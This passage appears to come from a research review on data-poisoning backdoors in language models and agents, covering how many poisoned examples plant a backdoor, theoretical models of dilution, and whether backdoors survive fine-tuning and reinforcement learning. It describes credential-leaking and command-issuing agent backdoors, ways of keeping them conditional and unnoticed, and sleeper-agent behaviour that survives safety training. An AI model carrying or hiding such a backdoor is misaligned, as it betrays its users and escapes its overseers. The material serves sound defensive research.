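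Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. The researchers trained four models on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, changing only the random seed, and the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training data, was almost the same for all four, so a developer could not have used it to tell which models had learned the backdoor.

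The amount of benign data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Results varied so much between seeds that a sizeable rise in the threshold over that range could have gone undetected. Each run also made two passes over its data, so runs with more benign examples trained for more steps. The extra steps may have helped the model learn the backdoor and hidden some of the effect of dilution. The experiment gives good evidence that the attack doesn't require a fixed share of poisoned data, but it doesn't establish that the number of poisoned examples required is constant.

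### When benign data helps the attacker

Benign data had a clearer effect on whether the installed backdoor stayed hidden. If an agent leaks credentials in ordinary conversations too, its owner is much more likely to notice. *SilentCall* counted a backdoor as conditional if it fired in at most 2% of conversations without the trigger. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors met this standard, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

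| Benign examples | Runs that installed the backdoor | Of these, runs that stayed conditional | Median rate of firing without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

*SilentCall* attributes this to the balance between poisoned and benign examples, but the number of benign examples explains the results at least as well. With 1,988 or more benign examples, 34 of 35 installed backdoors stayed conditional, compared with 4 of 28 with fewer. That cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in new experiments. Either way, the model seems to need many examples of normal behaviour to learn when it should not issue the extra command.

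A larger clean dataset can make a backdoor more dangerous, because the model learns from the clean data to hide it. Clean data can also help a model learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that had failed on their own worked when combined with clean data.

### Why the thresholds differ

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies widely between experiments, even when it hardly changes with the amount of clean data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how much this number depends on the training setup. Lelle used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of new parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The model was trained to detect malicious prompts, and the backdoor made it label them harmless. The clean data stayed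 at 546 examples throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect, 15 gave a 31% success rate, and 25 gave 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 58% with five. With 25 examples, using a smaller adapter lowered the success rate from 100% to 53%, and using a longer trigger made of common words lowered it to 79%.

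| Experiment | What the backdoor does | Poisoned examples needed | Clean data tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 | Labels malicious prompts harmless | About 23 for 90% success | 546 examples |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Answers harmful requests | About 30 to 34 for 80%, by the fitted curve | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Switches to German | 50 to 90 for 80% | 1,000 to 100,000 |
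| *SilentCall*, Qwen3-4B | Leaks credentials | At least 750 for 90%, more often 1,000 or more | 795 to 3,181 |

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show why *SilentCall* needed so much more poison. One likely reason is that its agents had to produce an exact command while also doing the user's task. Another is that its benign conversations also contained dates, so the model had to learn to behave differently for one particular year. The trigger in the language-switching runs was an unusual phrase that ordinary questions would almost never contain.

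Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, compared many designs while keeping the count fixed at 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones. Their attack had no special trigger. It made models slip a chosen word, or a word of a chosen kind, into one type of writing, such as poems. Success varied greatly across 12 models and dozens of designs:

- Mentioning the word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate.
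- Asking for texts of 1,000 words instead of 100 cut it from 34% to 11%.
- Training on the users' requests as well as the replies cut it from 39% to 18%.

Model size had no clear effect, unlike in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues. Training method made the largest difference, with an average success rate of 43.1% for LoRA and 4.7% for updating all of the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues think the poison has more influence when training can change only a small set of parameters. But their LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times higher, and the experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that this alone could account for much of the gap.

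Most of these factors change how much a model learns from each poisoned example. A higher learning rate makes each adjustment larger, more passes over the data repeat the adjustment, and extra mentions of a word give the model more to learn from in the same example. Adding ordinary clean examples has none of these effects and, as in pretraining, rarely involves the trigger. That would explain why one attack needs 20 poisoned examples and another needs 1,000, but neither needs many more in a larger dataset. It also suggests that the pattern is most likely to break when the added clean data contains the trigger or something close to it.

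## Theory: when the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

The experiments suggest that extra clean data barely weakens a backdoor because clean data almost never contains the trigger. A model with one adjustable weight is enough to show how this could work and when it would stop working.

### An illustration with one weight

As an illustration rather than a description of a real network, suppose a program scores each text for how fully it shows the attacker's behaviour, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The score equals a weight *v* if the text contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Training starts with *v* at 0 and goes through the data once, one example at a time.

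On a poisoned example the right score is 1, and gradient descent on the squared error moves the weight part of the way there:

*v* ← *v* + η(1 − *v*)

Here η is the learning rate. On a clean example the trigger is absent, so changing *v* wouldn't change the score. The gradient is zero and the weight stays where it is. After *k* poisoned examples,

*v* = 1 − (1 − η)^*k*

The weight doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, *n*. With a learning rate of 0.05, 50 poisoned examples bring the weight to 0.92, whether the dataset has a thousand clean examples or a billion. Reaching 0.8 takes 32 poisoned examples, or 64 at half the learning rate.

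### How the share comes back

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the model from relying too heavily on any of them. If the poison is evenly spaced, the gap between poisoned examples is *n*/*k* steps, or one divided by the poison share, and *v* shrinks throughout. The table covers 50 poisoned examples at a learning rate of 0.05, with decay removing a hundred-thousandth of the weight at each step.

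| Training examples | Poison share | Final weight without decay | Final weight with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 0.01% | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 5 million | 0.001% | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The same attack fails from dilution at the last two sizes, so someone who tested only the first two would wrongly conclude that the number of poisoned examples is nearly all that matters.

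Clean examples that happen to contain the trigger have a similar effect, because each one pulls the weight back toward zero. With *c* such examples, *v* tends toward *k*/(*k* + *c*). Suppose one clean text in 100,000 contains the trigger and the attacker adds 50 poisoned texts. With 100,000 clean texts, *c* is about 1 and *v* tends toward 0.98. With 10 million, *c* is about 100 and *v* tends toward 0.33.

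Batch size can also matter. When training averages the gradients from a batch of *B* examples, a single poisoned one moves the weight only 1/*B* as much as it would alone. This doesn't affect the comparison if every run uses the same batch size. But if a developer increases the batch size in proportion to the dataset and keeps the learning rate the same, the total effect of *k* poisoned examples on the weight falls in proportion to their share. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which offsets some of this. Most language models are also trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. For a weight that only poisoned examples affect, Adam would cancel most of the 1/*B* reduction.

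Dilution does reduce how well real language models memorise particular texts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating some of them up to 256 times. For a given number of copies, a model with 8 billion parameters memorised less from the larger dataset on nearly all of their tests. They also trained smaller models with the texts inserted during only part of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had forgotten them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it remembered more than if they had been spread throughout.

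This looks like the column with decay. A biography consists mostly of ordinary words, so clean text keeps adjusting the parameters that store it, and a larger dataset has more clean text between one copy and the next. A backdoor with a rare trigger should decay less, though a real network has no weight reserved for the trigger alone. The experiments also differ in what they measure. Wei and colleagues could detect small changes in how well a model remembered a text, while most backdoor experiments measure whether an attack passes a threshold, and an attack with more poison than it needs can weaken and still pass.

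### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) reached a similar conclusion about the number of poisoned examples without modeling the steps of training. Their learner chooses from a fixed set of two-class classifiers, picking one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The attacker takes random examples from one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, and labels them as the other class.

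Whether this can work depends on whether the set includes a classifier that is right about ordinary inputs and wrong about triggered ones. Manoj and Blum define a quantity for this, the memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs that the learner could label in any way it liked without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. If the capacity for triggered inputs is zero, they prove that no amount of poison can plant a backdoor. If it is at least one, the attack succeeds once the number of poisoned examples is on the order of

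(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the largest fraction of triggered inputs on which the attacker will accept failure, and δ is the chance that a random draw of poisoned examples leaves the failure rate above ε. VC is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

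The formula does not include the amount of clean data because adding clean examples never forces the learner to stop fitting the poisoned ones. It only rules out classifiers that misjudge ordinary inputs. In the proof, some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly, so the learner ends up with one that makes no errors on either. A classifier from a limited set that assigns the attacker's label to enough random triggered examples will also assign it to most new ones, for the same reason that ordinary learning carries over to new data.

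A linear classifier's memorization capacity can be positive or zero, depending on the clean data. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, but the clean inputs vary in only 90 independent directions. The capacity is then at least 10, so an attacker could plant 10 backdoors at once. If the clean inputs instead fill a solid region of the space, and triggered inputs must stay within it, the capacity is zero. Any tilt of the dividing line that changes how the model classifies triggered inputs also changes how it classifies some clean ones.

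The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, which may be far more than an attacker needs. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters the guarantee would require billions of poisoned examples, but 250 documents were enough in practice. The guarantee also gets weaker as models get larger, whereas larger language models have mostly been easier to poison.

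It also matters that this learner fits its training data perfectly, which a language model trained on web text for a single pass does not come close to doing. A learner that trades some accuracy for simplicity might fail to fit a few poisoned examples, especially when they are a tiny part of the data. Manoj and Blum prove that limiting the size of a linear classifier's weights can make it impossible to fit a sufficiently contaminated dataset.

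### When one example is enough

For some models a single poisoned example is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove this without assuming that the attacker has seen any of the clean data. The attacker does need to know the size of the training set, the training method and its settings, a limit on the model's outputs, and the greatest length *R* of any clean example. (Each example is a list of numbers, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow.)

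The simplest case is a direction that clean data doesn't use, such as a pixel that is black in every image. A linear classifier *f* minimises

½‖*f*‖² + *C* × (sum of the errors on all examples)

where the first term penalises large weights and *C* sets how much errors count against them. Along the unused direction, the clean examples have no effect on the weight. Peinemann and colleagues show that the backdoor is then certain to take hold if the poisoned example is longer than 1/√*C*, however large the dataset is. The poisoned classifier also gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as one without poison. They checked this by adding an empty dimension to real datasets, and the predictions of the two models on 100 test inputs were identical to two decimal places.

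The result depends on summing the errors. Many training procedures average them, which is the same as setting *C* = *c*/*n* for some constant *c*. The poisoned example must then be longer than √(*n*/*c*), so a dataset 100 times larger requires a poisoned example ten times as long. With *k* copies of the example, the requirement becomes √(*n*/(*ck*)), which depends only on the poisoned share, *k*/*n*. Clean data doesn't counteract the poison in the unused direction, but the penalty on large weights can still make the share matter, as weight decay did in the illustration.

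If clean data uses every direction, the attacker picks one at random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is usually almost at right angles to any given example, so clean data has little effect along it. Let τ be a bound on the cosine of the angle between the poison and every clean example, which is zero when they are exactly at right angles. The poisoned example's length *r* must satisfy

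*r* > ½(*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*))

When τ is zero, the required length reduces to 1/√*C*. Otherwise it is roughly *n*τ*R* for a large dataset. With *R* = 1 and τ = 0.1, it is about 100 for a thousand examples and 10,000 for a hundred thousand. The attacker still needs only one example, but that example must be more extreme when the dataset is larger.

This is a worst case, in which all the clean examples counteract the poison. Peinemann and colleagues tried the attack on seven datasets of images, emails, medical measurements and other records, with up to 50,000 training examples. The attack worked with much shorter poison than the worst case requires, and on three of the datasets the poison was no longer than the longest clean example.

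The proof also extends to ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This extension requires very wide layers, units without constant offsets, and weights that stay close to their random starting values. Under these conditions, if the poisoned example is strong enough, the network will very probably give it the attacker's label at some point in training. If the network still does so when training ends, a strong enough trigger will change its answer for any input. The required strength again depends on the size of the dataset.

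These results don't imply that one document could plant a backdoor in a language model. An attacker can multiply a list of numbers by 100, but there is no obvious way to do the same to a word. The proofs also don't cover whether anyone would notice such an example in the data.

### An analysis in which the share matters

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, appear to disagree. In their analysis three things determine how well an attack works: the poison share, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. They warn that a small share will lead to poor results on triggered inputs. Their main bound has this form:

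error on triggered inputs ≤ (error on the whole poisoned dataset's distribution) / (poison share) + overlap term

The overlap term is small when the trigger moves inputs far from clean ones. The division by the share comes from averaging. Suppose a model is wrong on 0.05% of all inputs. If 1% of inputs carry the trigger, the model can be wrong on at most 5% of them. If only 0.1% carry it, the model can be wrong on up to half of them.

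But the overall error also changes as the dataset grows. If the overlap term is negligible and the overall error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, dividing the error by the poisoned share, *k*/*n*, leaves a bound that depends only on *k*, the number of poisoned examples. Errors can fall at about this rate in Manoj and Blum's setting, where a perfect classifier exists. If the error falls only as 1/√*n*, the attacker must increase the number of poisoned examples in proportion to √*n* to keep the same guarantee. A dataset 100 times larger would then require 10 times as many poisoned examples, so their share would fall to a tenth of what it was.

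The results don't conflict, because the bound only limits how poorly an attack can perform. The limit loosens as the share shrinks, but that doesn't prove that the attack becomes less effective. Wang and colleagues also hold the share fixed in their theorems about growing datasets, and they leave open what happens when it shrinks toward zero. Their results agree with the other proofs about unused directions. If clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction works. For bell-shaped data that varies in every direction, the trigger must grow at least as fast as √(ln *n*).

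They guess that the answer for a shrinking share depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm, and they give nearest-neighbour classifiers as an example. Such a classifier labels an input by a majority vote among the training examples closest to it. If triggered inputs lie far from all clean ones and the classifier uses five neighbours, three poisoned examples win the vote in a dataset of any size. But theorists often let the number of neighbours grow with the dataset to make the classifier more accurate. If that number is the square root of the dataset's size, the attacker needs 51 poisoned examples among 10,000 and 501 among a million, even though the data and the trigger are the same as before.

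### Trading share against trigger strength

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) try to explain why poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of examples. They ask how strong a trigger must be when a given share of the training data is poisoned, and whether the answer changes when a network learns its own features.

Their clean data forms two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those examples a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. (Because π counts only one of two equal classes, it is twice the share of the whole dataset.) The model is a single unit:

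*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*

The first part is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's position along a direction *u*, and β sets the weight of this squared feature. Seddik and Seddik compare two models. One lacks the squared feature and represents a "lazy" network, whose internal features hardly change during training. The other has *u* already pointing along the trigger and represents a network that has learned a feature suited to the data.

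In the linear model, the poison shifts the weights toward the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, because a fraction π of the examples each contribute a shift proportional to α. The trigger also moves a test input by α in that direction, so the push toward the wrong label is proportional to πα². With the squared feature, the trigger contributes α² instead of α. Training gives that feature a weight proportional to πα², and a triggered input multiplies this weight by α², so the push is proportional to πα⁴.

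The attack works equally well as long as this push stays the same. The required strength therefore follows

- α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning
- α ∝ π^(−1/4) with feature learning

Suppose the attacker has 100 poisoned examples and the clean data keeps growing. The table uses the formulas Seddik and Seddik derive for very small poisoned shares. It assumes a target success rate of 90% and classes far enough apart for 93% accuracy on clean inputs. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger's direction.

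| Examples in the poisoned class | π | Strength needed without feature learning | Strength needed with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 793 | 33.5 |

With 100 times more data, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning. The attack barely changes clean accuracy in either case, because the change is at most proportional to π².

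Seddik and Seddik present this as the theoretical counterpart of the finding that the number of poisoned documents doesn't grow with the dataset. But feature learning weakens the dependence on share without removing it. If the attacker can't strengthen the trigger, πα⁴ stays the same only if π does, so the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the dataset. Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen their triggers for larger datasets. Their fine-tuning runs also kept the model the same, yet a hundredfold increase in data made little difference.

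The mismatch may come from the spread of the clean data. In this theory, clean examples vary along the trigger's direction, so some look slightly triggered, and the model learns to give those their ordinary label. The required trigger strength is proportional to that spread. If the spread is zero, a trigger of any strength works at any share, and the trigger's direction is unused by clean data, as in the other proofs. A rare phrase that never appears in clean text is probably closer to this case than to one where clean data follows a bell curve along that direction.

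The experiments don't test the very small shares that matter for pretraining. Seddik and Seddik sampled 10,000 training points from bell curves fitted to image datasets and varied π from 1% to 36%. The results matched both exponents. They also trained ordinary networks on images, and those that learned features needed weaker triggers than lazy ones at every share tested.

A more basic limitation is that the model starts with its feature already aimed at the trigger. Much of what needs explaining is whether a network would find that direction from a handful of poisoned examples. When the researchers trained the direction too, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible alignment. They also calculate that the squared feature begins to matter once the alignment exceeds about π^(1/4) of its maximum. This threshold is 32% when π is 1% and 10% when π is 0.01%, so a less accurate feature can help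 when poison is rarer. But the calculation takes the alignment as given, and rarer poison may also make the alignment harder to learn.

### What remains unexplained in language models

The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results has something in common with the one-weight illustration. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(0.86 / attack success rate) = 0.86^*k* × ln *n*

The left side measures how far the attack is from its ceiling of 86%. Each poisoned example shrinks this gap by 14%, much as each one shrank 1 − *v* in the illustration, and the dataset's size affects only the starting gap, ln *n*. The ln *n* could arise because a model that has seen *n* examples without the attacker's behaviour might give that behaviour a probability of about 1/*n*, whose logarithm is −ln *n*. The formulas for GPT-3.5-turbo and Pythia have the same shape, but other equations could fit about as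 well, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Other findings fit the illustration less well. In the illustration, a learning rate 16 times higher cuts the number of poisoned examples needed to about a sixteenth, but for GPT-3.5-turbo the number fell only from 90 to 20. Whether poisoned samples arrive together or apart should also matter little, as long as each update is small, but Pythia needed more of them when they were packed densely into batches. Adam might explain this, because the size of its updates depends less on how many poisoned samples are in the batch.

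The effect of data order is harder to explain. In the illustration, clean examples have no effect on the trigger's weight, whether they come before or after the poison. But in the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, clean examples after the poison gradually removed the backdoor, and clean examples before it seemed to make the backdoor harder to learn. Manoj and Blum's proofs can't explain this, because their learner uses all the data at once.

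These theories also don't give the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. The VC dimension gives a figure far too large to be useful for a language model, and the formulas for trigger strength require a measure of how strongly a phrase stands out inside the network. Without one, there is no way to calculate why the gibberish attack needed somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, or to predict how many a more complicated behaviour would need.

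## Experiments on whether backdoors survive later training

In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents planted a backdoor in models that had only been pretrained, but few people use a model at that stage. Developers first post-train it, usually on data they have chosen and checked themselves. An attacker who can only poison web data therefore needs a backdoor that still works in the finished assistant, after training that the attacker can't see or influence.

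### The stages after pretraining

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations by predicting each token of a good reply, as it earlier did with web text. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies to the same request, with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

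In a real network, clean post-training can change the parameters a backdoor depends on, so the backdoor may not survive intact as it would in the simplest version of the one-weight illustration. Post-training can also make a backdoor show up in conversation. A model trained only on web text may have learned the attacker's behaviour but be unable to show it in a conversation because it hasn't yet learned how conversations work.

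### Two early studies that disagreed

Zhang and colleagues trained their poisoned models to be helpful and safe, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tested four attacks, each with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. In three of them, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt, or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model make false claims or favor certain products.

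Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The attack on refusals didn't make the models measurably less safe, but the trigger still changed their behaviour, often producing broken text instead of a refusal or a harmful answer. The researchers suspect that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, weren't capable enough to learn this attack properly. So safety training may have removed the backdoor, or the models may never have fully learned it.

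The gibberish attack also worked at much lower poisoning rates, with a clear effect from 0.001% upward. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, about two and a half times as much text as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. A fairly small amount of poison can therefore produce this simple behaviour even after post-training, at least in a dataset of that size.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to show hidden behaviours, such as writing insecure code, when a cue appeared. These backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, particularly from smaller models.

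Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Their work shows that a well-established backdoor can survive safety training, but it does not show that a few web pages could create one that strong. Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on which kind of clean training a developer tries. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication with Llama models, predicts that a kind of training missing from the original tests would have removed the original backdoors too.

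A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a backdoor is completely gone. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning can stop an agent from carrying out the attacker's action while the agent still recognises the trigger. The broken text in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues may be another example, and a developer who tested only for harmful answers would have missed it.

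### Ordinary clean data and data that opposes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives continued pretraining on clean data. They trained Pythia with poisoned data until the backdoor that switches from English to German worked almost every time, then continued for at least 1,700 steps without poison. The attack success rate declined slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been spread out earlier, but not in any simple way. In one run, the backdoor weakened faster at first than in another but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

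In a separate test, Pythia was trained on five batches of pure poison just before the end of its original training schedule, then on clean text for the rest of the schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. A backdoor that lost 10 percentage points between the 10th and 100th clean steps would lose about another 10 by the 1,000th and another 10 by the 10,000th. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so the backdoor became harder to find by accident even as it weakened.

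These tests used thousands of poisoned samples packed closely together, followed by clean text only. In a more realistic attack, the poison is scattered. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random places in the training data, the last one comes, on average, with 0.4% of pretraining left. The effects of earlier ones have more time to fade, but training won't end with a long clean stretch unless the developer creates one. Some developers finish pretraining with a phase that emphasises high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison is unknown.

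Training that directly opposed the backdoor worked much faster. Souly and colleagues used answers in German as a stand-in for harmful answers, so their version of safety training taught the model to answer German questions in English. They applied this to two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 opposing examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and with at least 100 the attack success rate was below 30%, though not zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

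So a small number of examples can be enough for the defender as well as the attacker, but the defender has to know which behaviour to train against. Safety training already discourages harmful answers, which may be why the attack on refusals was the one that did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary training examples rarely make gibberish a likely reply, so post-training has little to correct.

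Souly and colleagues don't present these tests as realistic post-training. They also note that OpenAI's service probably fine-tunes only a small set of parameters, in which case the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor may have been unusually easy to overwrite. They did not post-train their main models, the ones they trained from scratch with 250 poisoned documents.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

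Hu and colleagues followed poison through a whole training pipeline. In their main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the Qwen3 models to become agents in three stages on clean data. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, roughly half of them about computer commands. The second was DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safety-related replies, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

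The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 triggered prompts. Their main measure is whether the agent issues the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, which may encounter the trigger many times and do damage the first time it obeys. A second measure, the chance of success on a single try, is closer to the attack success rate in other experiments. The table shows both measures after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

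| Model | Ordinary-text trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary-text trigger, single try | Rare-string trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare-string trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every try had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

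1 − (1 − *p*)^32

If every try had the same independent chance of success, repeated tries would raise a 1% chance per try to more than 27%. For the rare string in the largest model, 1.8% per try would become about 44%, but the measured figure was only 10.5%. The successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or runs. The agent never obeyed on most prompts and obeyed about one time in six on the rest. More tries therefore help an attacker less than this calculation suggests.

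Post-training mostly made this backdoor more active. With the rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 0.4% of prompts after pretraining, because it hadn't yet learned the conversation format. The rate rose to 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 13.8% after DPO, then fell to 10.5% after reinforcement learning. With the ordinary-text trigger, the rate stayed between 91% and 93% through all three stages. None of the clean data specifically taught the model not to issue the attacker's command.

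The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. With a second way of writing them, the ordinary-text trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model, at the same poison share. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents can explain such a large difference between the two designs.

### Half a million documents is not a small count

Poisoning 0.1% of the data took half a million short documents, about 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiments. For a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the agent attack would take about 75 million such documents if it depends on their share of the data, but half a million would still be enough if it depends on their number.

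Hu and colleagues did a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents. When given the rare trigger string, the largest model issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in about 22 of 32,000 individual tries (0.07%). It never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger, and neither did models trained without poison, so a trace of the backdoor had probably survived. The backdoor was far weaker than in the matching run at 0.1%, where the model issued the command on 20% of prompts.

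The ordinary-text trigger did no better at small counts, although it was much more effective at 0.1%. With 2,500 documents, the 0.6-billion-parameter agent never issued the command, and the 1.7-billion-parameter agent issued it on 0.2% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and on none by the end of training. With 250 documents, neither agent issued it even straight after supervised fine-tuning, so the later stages can't have removed the backdoor.

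There are no results for this trigger between 2,500 and about half a million documents. The attack must become effective somewhere in that range, at least for the two smaller models, but nobody knows where, or whether that threshold changes as the dataset grows. The experiments show that a complicated backdoor can survive a clean pipeline, but not that a small, constant number of documents is enough for this.

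### What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do

Backdoors planted after pretraining can fade much more during supervised fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied an attacker who publishes a backdoored model that a developer then adapts into a software-engineering agent. At first, the backdoor made the agent leak credentials on all 100 triggered test inputs. The table shows how much of the backdoor remained after each stage of the developer's clean training.

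| Model | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The clean examples came from the same kind of software task as the backdoor. They taught the agent what to do in situations where the attacker wanted it to leak credentials, but they never included the trigger. They probably weakened the backdoor more than general text would have. The agent still leaked credentials on 7% of triggered inputs, which could be serious if an attacker can trigger it repeatedly.

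Reinforcement learning barely changed the results, as Hu and colleagues also found. But it ran for only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 updates for supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning has less effect per step. In a second test, where the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why it rose or whether the result would replicate.

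Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the behaviour earns a higher score. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to consult an outside source that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Because the source gave correct answers, these rare attempts scored well in reinforcement learning, which made them more common. By the end of training, the models consulted the source on 40% to 98% of prompts like those in training, and on 13% to 30% of unfamiliar ones.

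The change could be sudden. Qwen3-8B never consulted the source in the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time. A developer who tested the model just before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong. The attack needs a working outside server and a training environment that lets the model reach it, and a developer can block that access.

Amplification also required enough of the behaviour to be present at the start. When Lai and colleagues began from a model trained with a lower poison share, the same reinforcement learning failed to amplify the behaviour. Because they used the same clean data both times, the poison count was lower too, so the comparison can't show whether share or count mattered. The result suggests a threshold for later amplification, and an attack success rate near zero may not reveal whether a model has reached it.

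### Do larger models keep more?

Hu and colleagues found that the attack on the finished agent was much stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over its rival, found the opposite after fine-tuning. They measured how far the poison shifted each model's preference, compared with a clean model of the same size, before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean safety and chat data. The table gives the results at a poison share of 0.1%.

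| Model | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Part of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models lost more of the shift even though they were trained on more poison, up to 20 times as much as the smallest. Within a single model size, extra poison also did little to preserve the shift. In the largest model, the remaining shift was 2.3 points at a poison share of 0.001% and 2.6 points at 0.1%, a hundred times as much. Each figure comes from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the small differences may be noise, but the overall decline is hard to dismiss as noise.

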